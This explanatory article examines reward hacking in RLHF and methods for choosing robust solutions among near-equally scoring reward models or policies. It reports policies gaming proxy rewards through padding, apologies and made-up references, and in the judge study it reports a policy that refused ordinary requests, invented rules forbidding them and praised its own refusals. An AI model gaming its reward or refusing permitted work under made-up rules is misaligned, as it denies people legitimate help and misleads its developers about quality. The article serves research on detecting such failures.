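# Choosing robust solutions when many reward models, or many policies, score almost equally well

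## Reward models and the two places where near-equal optima arise

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use that number in place of human judgement when they train another AI system, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and language model developers use it for qualities that no simple program can check, such as how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is.

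Fitting the reward model and training the policy are both optimisation problems, and each has many solutions that score almost equally well. Two reward models that fit the same data may score unfamiliar text quite differently, and two policies with the same average score may write very different text. Some of these solutions can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises the score it trains on (the proxy reward) without raising the quality the developers want (the true reward), or while lowering it. Robust selection methods try to pick, from many solutions with similar scores, one that also does well on the true reward.

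### Fitting a reward model to preference pairs

Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

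Training adjusts the network's weights until the formula gives high probability to the choices that the annotators made. The loss for one pair, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write in its standard form, is

loss = −ln σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

and the objective is its average over all pairs in the data.

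Suppose the network gives the winning response a score of 1.2 and the losing one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and gradient descent would push the winning response's score above the losing one's. Widening a correct gap from 0.8 to 2.0 lowers the loss to 0.13, but each further increase in the gap reduces the loss by less.

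The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, which is harmless. A more serious gap is that the loss has no term for responses unlike any that the annotators saw, so their scores depend on how the network happens to generalise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can learn to include apologies and keep doing so without lowering its score.

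### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This doesn't change any weights, whereas reinforcement learning updates the policy itself. In a common variant, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and an update raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Over thousands of steps, these updates can make the policy very different from the original.

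Researchers measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats. Choosing the best of 4 responses gives a divergence of about 0.6 nats, the best of 1,000 about 6, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

A proxy reward can come from a network trained on human choices, rules that check a mathematical answer, or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

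### The gold-reward experiment

Researchers had seen policies exploit reward models before 2022, but measuring the effect with human labels was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Because the gold model could score any output without human labels, they could track both the proxy and gold rewards throughout optimisation.

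The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, flattened, and then turned down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, simple formulas matched the gold score:

- best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the rate at which further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and his co-authors proposed this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller β. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

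Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for instance, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, part of each gain in proxy score would come from noise (half, if noise and signal varied equally), but selecting on the proxy would never lower the gold score.

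Later studies found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 ratings. Most policies trained against judges that did not reason before scoring reached the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

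Their study also exposed a weakness in the design. Policies trained against judges that do reason before scoring also earned high marks from the gold judge. When the researchers read one such policy's highly scored outputs, they found it refusing ordinary requests, inventing usage rules that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. A gold reward model only approximates the true reward, and a policy can exploit it too. After hard optimisation, a high gold score is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a low one is of failure.

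### The KL penalty and its cost

The usual remedy charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, commonly the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the form given by the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximises

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt, y the response and β now the weight of the penalty. Implementations estimate the KL term token by token, as the log-probability of each token under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The annotators compared responses from an early model, so the reward model should be most accurate on text which that model would plausibly write.

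How the penalty works can be seen in the exact solution of this objective, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyse reward hacking in image generators. The ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(R/β)

If the reference model would produce two outputs equally often, but one has a proxy reward 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the trained policy will produce that one e² times, or about 7.4 times, as often as the other, whatever their true rewards. If their proxy rewards are equal, the policy will produce them equally often, even if one is excellent and the other is fraudulent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about the penalty in general, which is that it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

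The KL penalty has a mixed record in experiments. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. Liu and colleagues found that adding a penalty did not prevent the collapse in gold score. Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty also slows training and limits how much the policy can learn, and that some recent model developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it kept the policy close to the base model's mixture of correct answers and hacks when training was moving it towards a better one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from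 Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without changing the proxy.

### Two landscapes

Optimisation researchers often picture an objective as a landscape in which each setting of the variables is a location and the objective's value there is its height. RLHF has two such landscapes, so a claim about robust optima means little unless it is clear which one it concerns.

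In the fitting landscape, the reward model's weights θ vary and the preference data stay fixed. The height is the average Bradley-Terry loss L(θ), and lower is better. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set contains

all θ with L(θ) ≤ min L + ε

In the policy landscape, the reward model is finished and its weights no longer change. The policy's weights φ vary, the height is the average proxy reward J(φ), and higher is better. Its near-optimal set contains

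all φ with J(φ) ≥ max J − ε

Best-of-n sampling searches the same reward model directly over outputs, so its near-optimal set contains all responses to a prompt that score within ε of the best. Nobody knows the exact minimum or maximum for a large network, so researchers have to measure ε from the best solution they have found.

Every θ in the fitting landscape defines its own policy landscape, with different peaks. Choosing a different reward model therefore changes the landscape on which the policy trains, whereas choosing a different policy only changes the position within that landscape. "Flat" also has a different meaning in each. A flat optimum in the fitting landscape is a reward model whose loss barely changes under perturbations to its weights, while in the policy landscape it is a policy whose proxy reward barely changes under perturbations to the policy's weights or outputs.

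There is evidence that near-equal solutions differ in both. On the fitting side, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, corrupting a different share of the preference labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. Accuracy on a standard test set predicted how well the resulting policies performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but reward models within the same narrow range of accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Two of Liu and colleagues' judges, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, are a clearer example. They agreed with the gold judge almost equally on fixed test data (85.94 and 85.99 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but only policies trained against the smaller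 one earned high gold scores. Only the smaller judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The models in both studies were trained differently from one another, so these comparisons show that equal accuracy can hide large differences, but not how much models trained with the same recipe would vary.

On the policy side, Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score for two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The methods had different gold scores at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning had lower gold scores than best-of-n at first but later reached a higher peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that such ties arise because a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

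### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a proxy reward is the amount of true reward lost when a policy is optimized hard against that proxy. Researchers measure it in several ways, which do not always agree.

Gao and colleagues measure overoptimisation by the gap between proxy and gold scores. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the "normalised drop height", which is the true reward at full optimisation minus the highest true reward reached along the way. They found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments where the true reward is known exactly, so the downturn was common but far from inevitable. Wen and colleagues use a "normalised drop ratio", which divides the gold reward gained by training on the proxy by the gain from training directly on the gold reward. A ratio of 1 means the two gains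 were equal, 0 means training on the proxy gained nothing, and a negative ratio means it reduced the gold reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a yes-or-no test, calling a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Suppose a policy starts at a true reward of 0.50, climbs to 0.70 and ends at 0.60 when the proxy reaches its maximum, whereas training on the true reward would have reached 0.90. The drop height is −0.10, so optimisation went too far. The drop ratio is 0.25, so training on the proxy achieved a quarter of the possible gain. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, no hacking took place, because 0.60 is still better than 0.50.

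### Three policies with one score

The table below is also invented. It describes three policies trained against the same reward model to answer factual questions. The tolerance ε is 0.005.

| Policy | Typical answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long and confident, with made-up references | 0.912 | 0.31 |
| B | Short and correct | 0.909 | 0.83 |
| C | Correct, wrapped in apologies | 0.910 | 0.62 |

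All three policies belong to the near-optimal set, and a procedure that picks the highest score picks A. Scoring the policies on more prompts would only confirm A's tiny lead. A more thorough search would add policies to the set, perhaps including one that scores 0.915 and is even worse. The proxy rewards give no reason to choose B, so choosing it requires information that the objective does not contain.

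In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that the difficulty is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For any ε above zero, even the set of all policies within ε of the best proxy reward contains such a pair, unless the proxy and the true reward rank every policy in the set identically or one of them is constant across it. The theorem doesn't establish how often a search would find a reversed pair, or how much true reward would be at stake. It also requires the set to be continuous. For a finite list of candidates, there are always proxies that differ from the true reward but never reverse its ranking, although nobody can tell from the proxy alone whether theirs is one of them.

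### Where the missing information could come from

One way to choose among solutions that score almost equally well is to prefer flat maxima. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp maxima, where a small change to the policy steeply lowers the proxy reward, so a flat maximum would be safer. Another way is to look for agreement between independent solutions. The ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) rely on this, since an error that one reward model acquired by accident is less likely to appear in several trained separately. Averaging combines the scores or weights of several solutions in the hope that their errors cancel. A held-out test evaluates a finished model with a check that was never used as a training signal. Skalse and colleagues similarly advise validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying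 it.

The first three rest on a conjecture about how exploitable solutions differ from sound ones, which could be false. A proxy can be wrong over a wide, flat region, and ten reward models trained on the same biased data can all make the same mistake. A held-out test adds new information directly, but only about the failures it covers.

A direct test of any of these criteria would collect many solutions with nearly the same objective value, select some by the criterion and others at random, and compare the true reward at the end. If the solutions were reward models, the test would also optimise hard against them before the comparison. Few studies do this. In work on mathematical test functions, every optimum is known beforehand, so researchers can check whether a search found the robust one, but those functions involve no preferences and no policy. Proofs establish that flatness implies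 accuracy under stated assumptions, which language models may not satisfy. Retraining one reward model with different random seeds shows how widely near-equal solutions vary, but not which to prefer. Fitting experiments change how the reward model is trained, by averaging or by favouring flat regions, while reinforcement-learning experiments leave it unchanged and penalise sharpness in the policy. Evolution strategies, which perturb a policy's weights at random and move towards the perturbations that score well, build a kind of robustness into the search. Developers' accounts of choosing among finished models document real decisions at full scale, but seldom allow a comparison with the model they rejected. In its agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, the UK AI Security Institute still lists the diagnosis of reward hacking as a research problem and calls for metrics and probes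 that reveal when a reward model's judgements disagree with held-out evaluations.

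## Test functions with known answers: finding many optima and choosing the robust one

Researchers test search algorithms on mathematical functions that may have one tall, narrow peak and dozens of lower ones, some of them broad. They know every peak in advance, so they can count how many a search found and check whether the point it chose stays good when the inputs change slightly. No complete list of peaks exists for a reward model or a policy.

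Most training is local search, which starts at one point and keeps moving to slightly better ones. It ends at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. A local optimum's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) note that deep learning practitioners rarely ask which local optimum they have reached, because they expect most to be nearly as good as the best. The paper argues that different optima in reinforcement learning can be substantially different strategies.

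### Random restarts

The simplest way past a poor local optimum is to start again from a random point and keep the best result. If a fraction p of all starting points lies in the basin of the best optimum, the chance that at least one of n independent starts reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, ten starts have a 40% chance of reaching the basin at least once, and twenty have a 64% chance. A 95% chance takes 59 starts, and a 99% chance takes 90. If only one starting point in a thousand lies in the basin, a 95% chance takes almost 3,000 starts.

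György and Kocsis (2014), in *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms*, use the same reasoning to prove that their restart methods eventually reach the maximum of any continuous function. If each start has probability q of landing close enough to the maximum, the chance that r starts all miss is at most (1 − q)^r, which shrinks to zero as r grows. Because q may be tiny, the proof gives no useful limit on how long this will take.

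Their main contribution is a rule for dividing effort among the restarts. Running every search to the end wastes evaluations on hopeless ones, but stopping searches early can discard a slow starter. Their algorithm, Metamax, keeps many searches open and decides in each round which of them to advance. It gives each search an optimistic estimate of where it will end:

best value so far + c · h(steps taken)

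The function h starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so a search that has taken few steps gets a larger bonus. The right value of c depends on how quickly the searches improve, which is unknown. Metamax avoids choosing a value by advancing every search that has the highest estimate for some positive c.

In the invented example below, four searches have taken 82 steps in total. The example uses the h from György and Kocsis's experiments, e^(−n/√t), where n is the number of steps a search has taken and t is the total for all searches.

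| Search | Steps | Best so far | Estimate, c = 0.1 | Estimate, c = 0.35 | Estimate, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| D | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A has the highest estimate when c is small, B when c is intermediate, and C when c is large, so all three take another step. D takes none, because B has both a better value and a larger bonus. The full version of Metamax also starts a new random search in every round.

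György and Kocsis compared Metamax with six other strategies on a wavy test function, averaging over 10,000 runs of up to 100,000 steps. In both two and ten dimensions, Metamax approached the highest peak fastest. Two of its rivals used half their steps to try out searches and the other half to continue whichever search was then ahead. In ten dimensions, allowing more steps sometimes made these rivals worse, because a search heading for a mediocre optimum can be ahead halfway through. Metamax also did best at tuning the learning rate and momentum of small neural networks, and on one of the two data sets it was the only strategy to find the best setting in every run.

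In theory, Metamax may need as many as the square of the number of evaluations a single search needs when it starts in the right basin. In the experiments, it needed only a logarithmic factor more. György and Kocsis advise using it only where the best run is much better than an average one. It also needs the exact value of the objective at every step, which training on small random batches usually doesn't provide.

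### Basin hopping, annealing and deliberate variety

Basin hopping repeatedly perturbs its current optimum strongly enough to leave the basin, runs a local search from the new point, and keeps the resulting optimum if it is better. This works well when good optima lie near one another, but the search may never reach the best one if it lies far away.

Simulated annealing instead lets the local search move downhill. It always accepts a step that improves the objective, and it accepts one that lowers the objective by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the run. A step that lowers the objective by 0.1 has a 37% chance of being accepted at T = 0.1, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance at T = 0.01. György and Kocsis remark that such methods can guarantee reaching the global optimum under some conditions, but are then usually very slow; faster settings lose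 the guarantee.

These methods search only for better optima and may return to the same one many times. Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO), by Zhou and colleagues, searches for different optima. It trains policies one after another and requires each to differ from all the earlier ones. For every sequence of actions the new policy tries, RSPO calculates how probable those actions are under each earlier policy. If they are improbable enough under all of them, the new policy learns from the original reward. Otherwise, it receives only a bonus for that sequence, which rewards actions the earlier policies rarely take. Once the new policy differs enough from the earlier ones, the bonus disappears and the policy trains on the original reward alone. A permanent bonus would be simpler, but it could move the policy away from the optima of the original reward.

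In a navigation game with four targets, RSPO found all four within four rounds, while restarting ordinary training found fewer. In the hardest version, targets with slightly higher rewards were much smaller, and RSPO was the only method tested that learned to reach the smallest, highest-reward target. In another game, two players could eat apples worth 2 points each or catch a monster together for 5 points each, but a player who met the monster alone lost 2. Ordinary restarts found only the apple-eating strategy. Over 20 rounds, RSPO also found strategies of waiting together at a corner or an edge, as well as the best strategy, chasing the monster together, which it found only with an extra bonus for unfamiliar rewards.

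Zhou and colleagues also trained four policies on each of two maps in the game StarCraft II. RSPO produced four visibly different strategies on each map, while restarts produced two. They judged these differences by eye because they knew of no good numerical measure for so complex a game. The count of targets in the navigation game is firmer evidence because the researchers placed the targets themselves.

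### When better search finds worse solutions

A higher peak is by definition a better answer on a test function, but it may be an exploit on a proxy reward. An algorithm that finds peaks more reliably will therefore also find exploits more reliably.

Suppose that 99 in every 100 candidates are honest. Their true rewards follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and their proxy rewards add an independent error with the same distribution. The remaining candidate is an exploit, with a higher proxy reward than any honest one and a true reward of −1. Someone draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward:

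| Candidates compared | Chance that an exploit wins | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | −1.00 |

Comparing ten candidates helps a good deal, but comparing 100 helps very little, and comparing 1,000 gives a worse result than choosing at random. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their gold scores.

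A weak search can give some accidental protection against narrow peaks, because random starts tend to miss them. If basins scale with the width of their peaks, a peak one-tenth as wide as another has a basin one-tenth as large in one dimension, but only one ten-billionth as large in ten dimensions. RSPO removes that protection. In the navigation game, finding the smallest, highest-reward target was a success because its reward was real. If the high reward had come from a quirk in a reward model, it would have been better to miss the target.

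### The optimiser's curse

Even when there are no exploits, the highest-scoring candidate's score is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all candidates are equally good, so that all the apparent improvement from more search is error. If each score is the true value plus an independent standard normal error, the winner's error is the largest of n draws from that distribution, which averages 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

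The expected disappointment is smaller when the candidates' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. At a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the decision maker picks the best alternative 98% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.07. The curse is therefore most severe among candidates that are almost equally good, as the members of a near-optimal set may be.

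### What shrinkage corrects

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each score towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and the error is normal with variance σ², the adjusted estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (score − m)

Suppose the policies from a training recipe have true average rewards with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Policy A scores 0.66 on 50 prompts, with a measurement error of 0.04. Policy B scores 0.64 on 800 prompts, with an error of 0.01. The formula multiplies A's lead over the mean by 0.2 and B's by 0.8, so A's estimate falls to 0.612 and B's to 0.632, which makes B the better choice.

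The order changed only because A's score was less precise. If both policies had answered the same number of prompts, shrinkage would have corrected the winner's expected value without changing which policy won. Shrinkage also corrects only the error that σ² describes, which in this example is the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts. More prompts would remove that uncertainty, but not a difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. To correct for that difference by shrinkage, developers would need to know how large it usually is, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

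Companies that test product changes have the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes companies choose to launch tend to have inflated estimates and invalid confidence intervals. The bias grows with the sampling noise and the selection threshold, and falls as the real effect grows (Mudd, 2025). The 2026 paper's method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, so that a poor choice of prior (the assumed m and τ²) does less damage.

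Shrinkage by a constant fraction also depends on normal errors. With normally distributed true values and errors of equal variance, the expected true value is half the score, however high the score is. This no longer holds when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. If the true values are still standard normal but the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a candidate with a score of 10 has an expected true value of about 0.4, and one with a score of 20 only about 0.2. An error of 20 is rare, but a true value of 10 is far rarer, so a very high score is almost certainly due to a large error. Searching harder therefore finds candidates with higher scores, but their expected true values are closer to average. Subtracting a fixed proportion from every score wouldn't fix this, because a score of 20 would still rank above a score of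 3.

### Two robust objectives

Robust optimisation changes what the search maximises. Instead of the value at a single point x, it uses the values in the neighbourhood of x, which it can summarise in two common ways. For a function f and a perturbation δ, these are

- average case: the expected value of f(x + δ), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution
- worst case: the lowest value of f(x + δ) over all δ no longer than a chosen radius

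Sanders, Everson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach for the Robust Optimisation of Expensive-to-Evaluate Functions*, define versions of both as possible measures of a design's robustness. They point out that the size of the neighbourhood must stay fixed, because otherwise the search could improve its result by shrinking the neighbourhood to a single point.

Consider a function with two Gaussian peaks, far enough apart not to affect each other. One has height 1.0 and width 0.05, and the other has height 0.9 and width 0.5, where width means the standard deviation of the bell curve. An ordinary search prefers the first. For the average-case objective with normal perturbations of standard deviation s, a peak of height a and width w has the value

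a · w / √(w² + s²)

at its centre. With s = 0.1, the narrow peak falls to about 0.45 and the broad one only to about 0.88, so the preference reverses. The two are equal at s ≈ 0.024. For smaller perturbations the narrow peak still wins, and for larger ones the broad peak does.

The worst-case objective gives a similar result here. Within a radius of 0.1 of each peak's centre, the lowest value is 0.14 for the narrow peak and 0.88 for the broad one. The narrow peak has the better worst case only when the radius is below about 0.023.

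In many dimensions, the average-case and worst-case objectives can rank the two peaks in opposite order. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and the taller peak is narrow in only one of them, with a width of 0.5 in all the others. A random perturbation of length 0.1 moves each coordinate, including the narrow one, by only about 0.001. The average-case objective therefore gives the taller peak 0.98 and the lower one 0.88. In the worst case, the whole perturbation lies along the narrow direction, and the taller peak scores 0.14 while the lower one still scores 0.88. Testing random perturbations can therefore make an optimum look flat even when a small change in one particular direction would sharply lower its score.

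Reinforcement learning already maximises a kind of average. In *Reinforcement-learning-based Algorithms for Optimization Problems and Applications to Inverse Problems*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use it to search for the maximum of an ordinary function. They prove that for very long search paths, their algorithm maximises the function's expected value over a distribution of points, minus a penalty on the size of the search rule's parameters. A peak much narrower than that distribution adds little to the average. But the algorithm also learns the distribution and can narrow it, so this average protects less against narrow peaks than an average over perturbations of a fixed size.

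### A Bayesian search for robust optima

Sanders and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could find a robust optimum with few evaluations. They used the worst-case objective with a radius of one-eighth the width of the search range. Checking every point in each neighbourhood would have taken far too many evaluations, so they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function's value at any point and how uncertain that prediction is.

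In each round, their algorithm draws many possible versions of the function from this model. For each version, it calculates how much a candidate neighbourhood would improve on the best one so far, then averages these improvements. An evolutionary search finds the neighbourhood with the highest average. The algorithm then evaluates the real function once inside that neighbourhood, adds the result to its data and refits the model. The researchers tried placing this evaluation at the centre, at a random point, or wherever the model was most uncertain.

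They ran each version 30 times on six test functions in two, five and ten dimensions, and compared it with an earlier method by ur Rehman and colleagues. Every run began with one more evaluation than there were dimensions. For the version that evaluated the most uncertain point, the table gives the median difference between the worst-case value in the neighbourhood it found and the worst-case value in the best neighbourhood. Lower is better, and the earlier method's results are in brackets.

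| Function | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumped bowl | 0.000 (0.828) | 0.047 (0.841) | 0.166 (0.554) |
| Levy03 | 0.276 (0.808) | 0.643 (1.821) | 2.847 (2.656) |
| Stepped sphere | 0.209 (1.762) | 0.181 (4.455) | 8.985 (9.061) |

Of these functions, the bumped bowl is most like the two-peak example, because the algorithm has to ignore a better but fragile region. In two dimensions, the new method found the robust answer in at least half its runs, and in ten dimensions it still did much better than the earlier method. The results depended heavily on where the algorithm evaluated the function. Evaluating it at the centre of the neighbourhood gave a median error of 0.972 in two dimensions, which was worse than the earlier method's.

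All the methods did worse in ten dimensions, and none found the robust optimum of Levy03 or the stepped sphere. The stepped sphere is a smooth bowl with a sudden drop in one corner, where the best values lie. That corner takes up 1/4 of the search range in two dimensions, 1/32 in five and 1/1,024 in ten, where 150 random evaluations would have a 14% chance of landing in it. Sanders and colleagues also suspect that the Gaussian process becomes too inaccurate in higher dimensions to identify the point where its predictions are most uncertain. Xu and colleagues cite advice against using Bayesian optimisation beyond about 20 dimensions.

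This experiment shows that a search can pass over a high but fragile point and find a robust one. It doesn't test whether robustness protects against a false objective, because the algorithm could evaluate the real function at any time and its success was measured using the same perturbation it was optimising for.

### Offline design optimisation

A closer parallel to reward models comes from design problems in which new experiments are too expensive to run during the search. Researchers might have measurements of how strongly some DNA sequences bind to a protein and want a sequence that binds more strongly. They train a neural network, the surrogate, to predict the measurement from the design, then search for a design with a high prediction. They check the result against the real function only at the end. Like a reward model, the surrogate can be very wrong about designs unlike its training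 data, and the search moves towards designs whose predictions are too high.

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) collected problems of this type in the benchmark *Design-Bench*. One uses laboratory measurements of all 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences, so researchers can hide the strongest binders from the surrogate and look up the true value of whatever the search proposes. Others use a physics simulator. In some, including a search for superconducting materials, the "real" function is itself a model fitted to data, so a high score has the same weakness as a high score from a gold reward model.

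*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, by Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), changes how the surrogate is trained. During training, the method starts from designs in the data and takes several steps in whichever direction raises the prediction, much as the final search will. It then adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

α · (average prediction at the designs it reached − average prediction at the designs in the data)

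Training therefore lowers the surrogate's predictions for designs that look good only because the search selected them, and raises them for designs with real measurements. The constant α controls the balance. If it is too small, the false peaks remain. If it is too large, the surrogate gives every unfamiliar design a low prediction, including the better ones the search is supposed to find. The equivalent for a reward model would be to optimise responses against it during training and lower their scores.

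Another approach adds a penalty during training to make the surrogate's predictions less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, arguing that a surrogate is unreliable where such changes would alter its predictions substantially. Their related paper, *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2024), penalises the size of the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to its weights. Both papers report better final designs when they add the penalty to existing optimisers.

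These methods perturb the surrogate's weights, so in the terms used for reward models, they work on the fitting landscape. Sanders and colleagues perturb the design instead. Studies of these methods also give better evidence about exploitation than the earlier test functions, because the search maximises one function and the researchers judge the result by another. But each study compares a surrogate trained in a new way with one trained in the usual way. None collects many surrogates with the same prediction error and tests whether the least sensitive one is the hardest to exploit.

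### What carries over to language models

Best-of-n sampling is the most direct application. Each response is a separate candidate that takes little compute to generate, and choosing the one with the highest score exposes the user to the optimiser's curse. The calculations about heavy-tailed errors and rare exploits apply with little change if someone can estimate how common such errors are among the model's responses.

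Retraining a policy takes much more computation than restarting a search on a test function. György and Kocsis could use 100,000 evaluations per run because each one took little time. If each restart is a complete reinforcement-learning run, reaching a 95% chance at p = 0.05 takes 59 training runs, so a developer who reruns training at all will usually have only a few results to compare. RSPO has the same difficulty because each new policy needs its own training run.

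The restarts also share a pretrained model, so they are not independent draws from the whole landscape. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the best basin is reachable from the pretrained model. If it is, each restart finds it with probability 0.1; if not, no restart can. Each restart still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of 59 restarts succeeds falls from 95% to about 50%. Starting from different pretrained models would fix this, but it would take even more compute.

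Shared errors also affect selection. If a shared component accounts for half the variance of the candidates' errors, the part of the winner's error caused by selection falls from 1.54 to 1.09 for ten candidates. But the winner's error still includes the shared component, which can't be detected by comparing the candidates.

High dimension is another problem. The robust-search experiment began to fail at ten variables, and Xu and colleagues consider 64 a large number. A language model has billions of weights. Gradients can still guide local search at that scale, but nobody can map the neighbourhood of a solution with a Gaussian process or sample enough random directions to be sure of finding a dangerous one. Methods for language models must use shortcuts, such as penalising the gradient or, in evolution strategies, averaging over a limited number of random perturbations to the weights.

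The choice of perturbation is the hardest part to transfer to reward models. In engineering it often comes from the problem itself. If a factory cuts parts to within a tenth of a millimetre, the designer should perturb the dimensions by a tenth of a millimetre. Sanders and colleagues also list inaccurate models among the reasons for wanting a robust design, but a reward model's mistakes need not behave like small movements of its input. If a reward model gives every response an extra 0.001 per word, averaging over slightly longer and shorter responses doesn't change the extra reward, because the increases and decreases cancel. A policy that has learned to pad its answers would pass such a test. Rewording its sentences wouldn't expose the padding either, as long as the answers stayed long. The test would have to change the length while keeping the content the same, and to choose that test,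 someone must already suspect that length is the problem.

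## Mathematical proof: when a flat maximum implies an accurate reward

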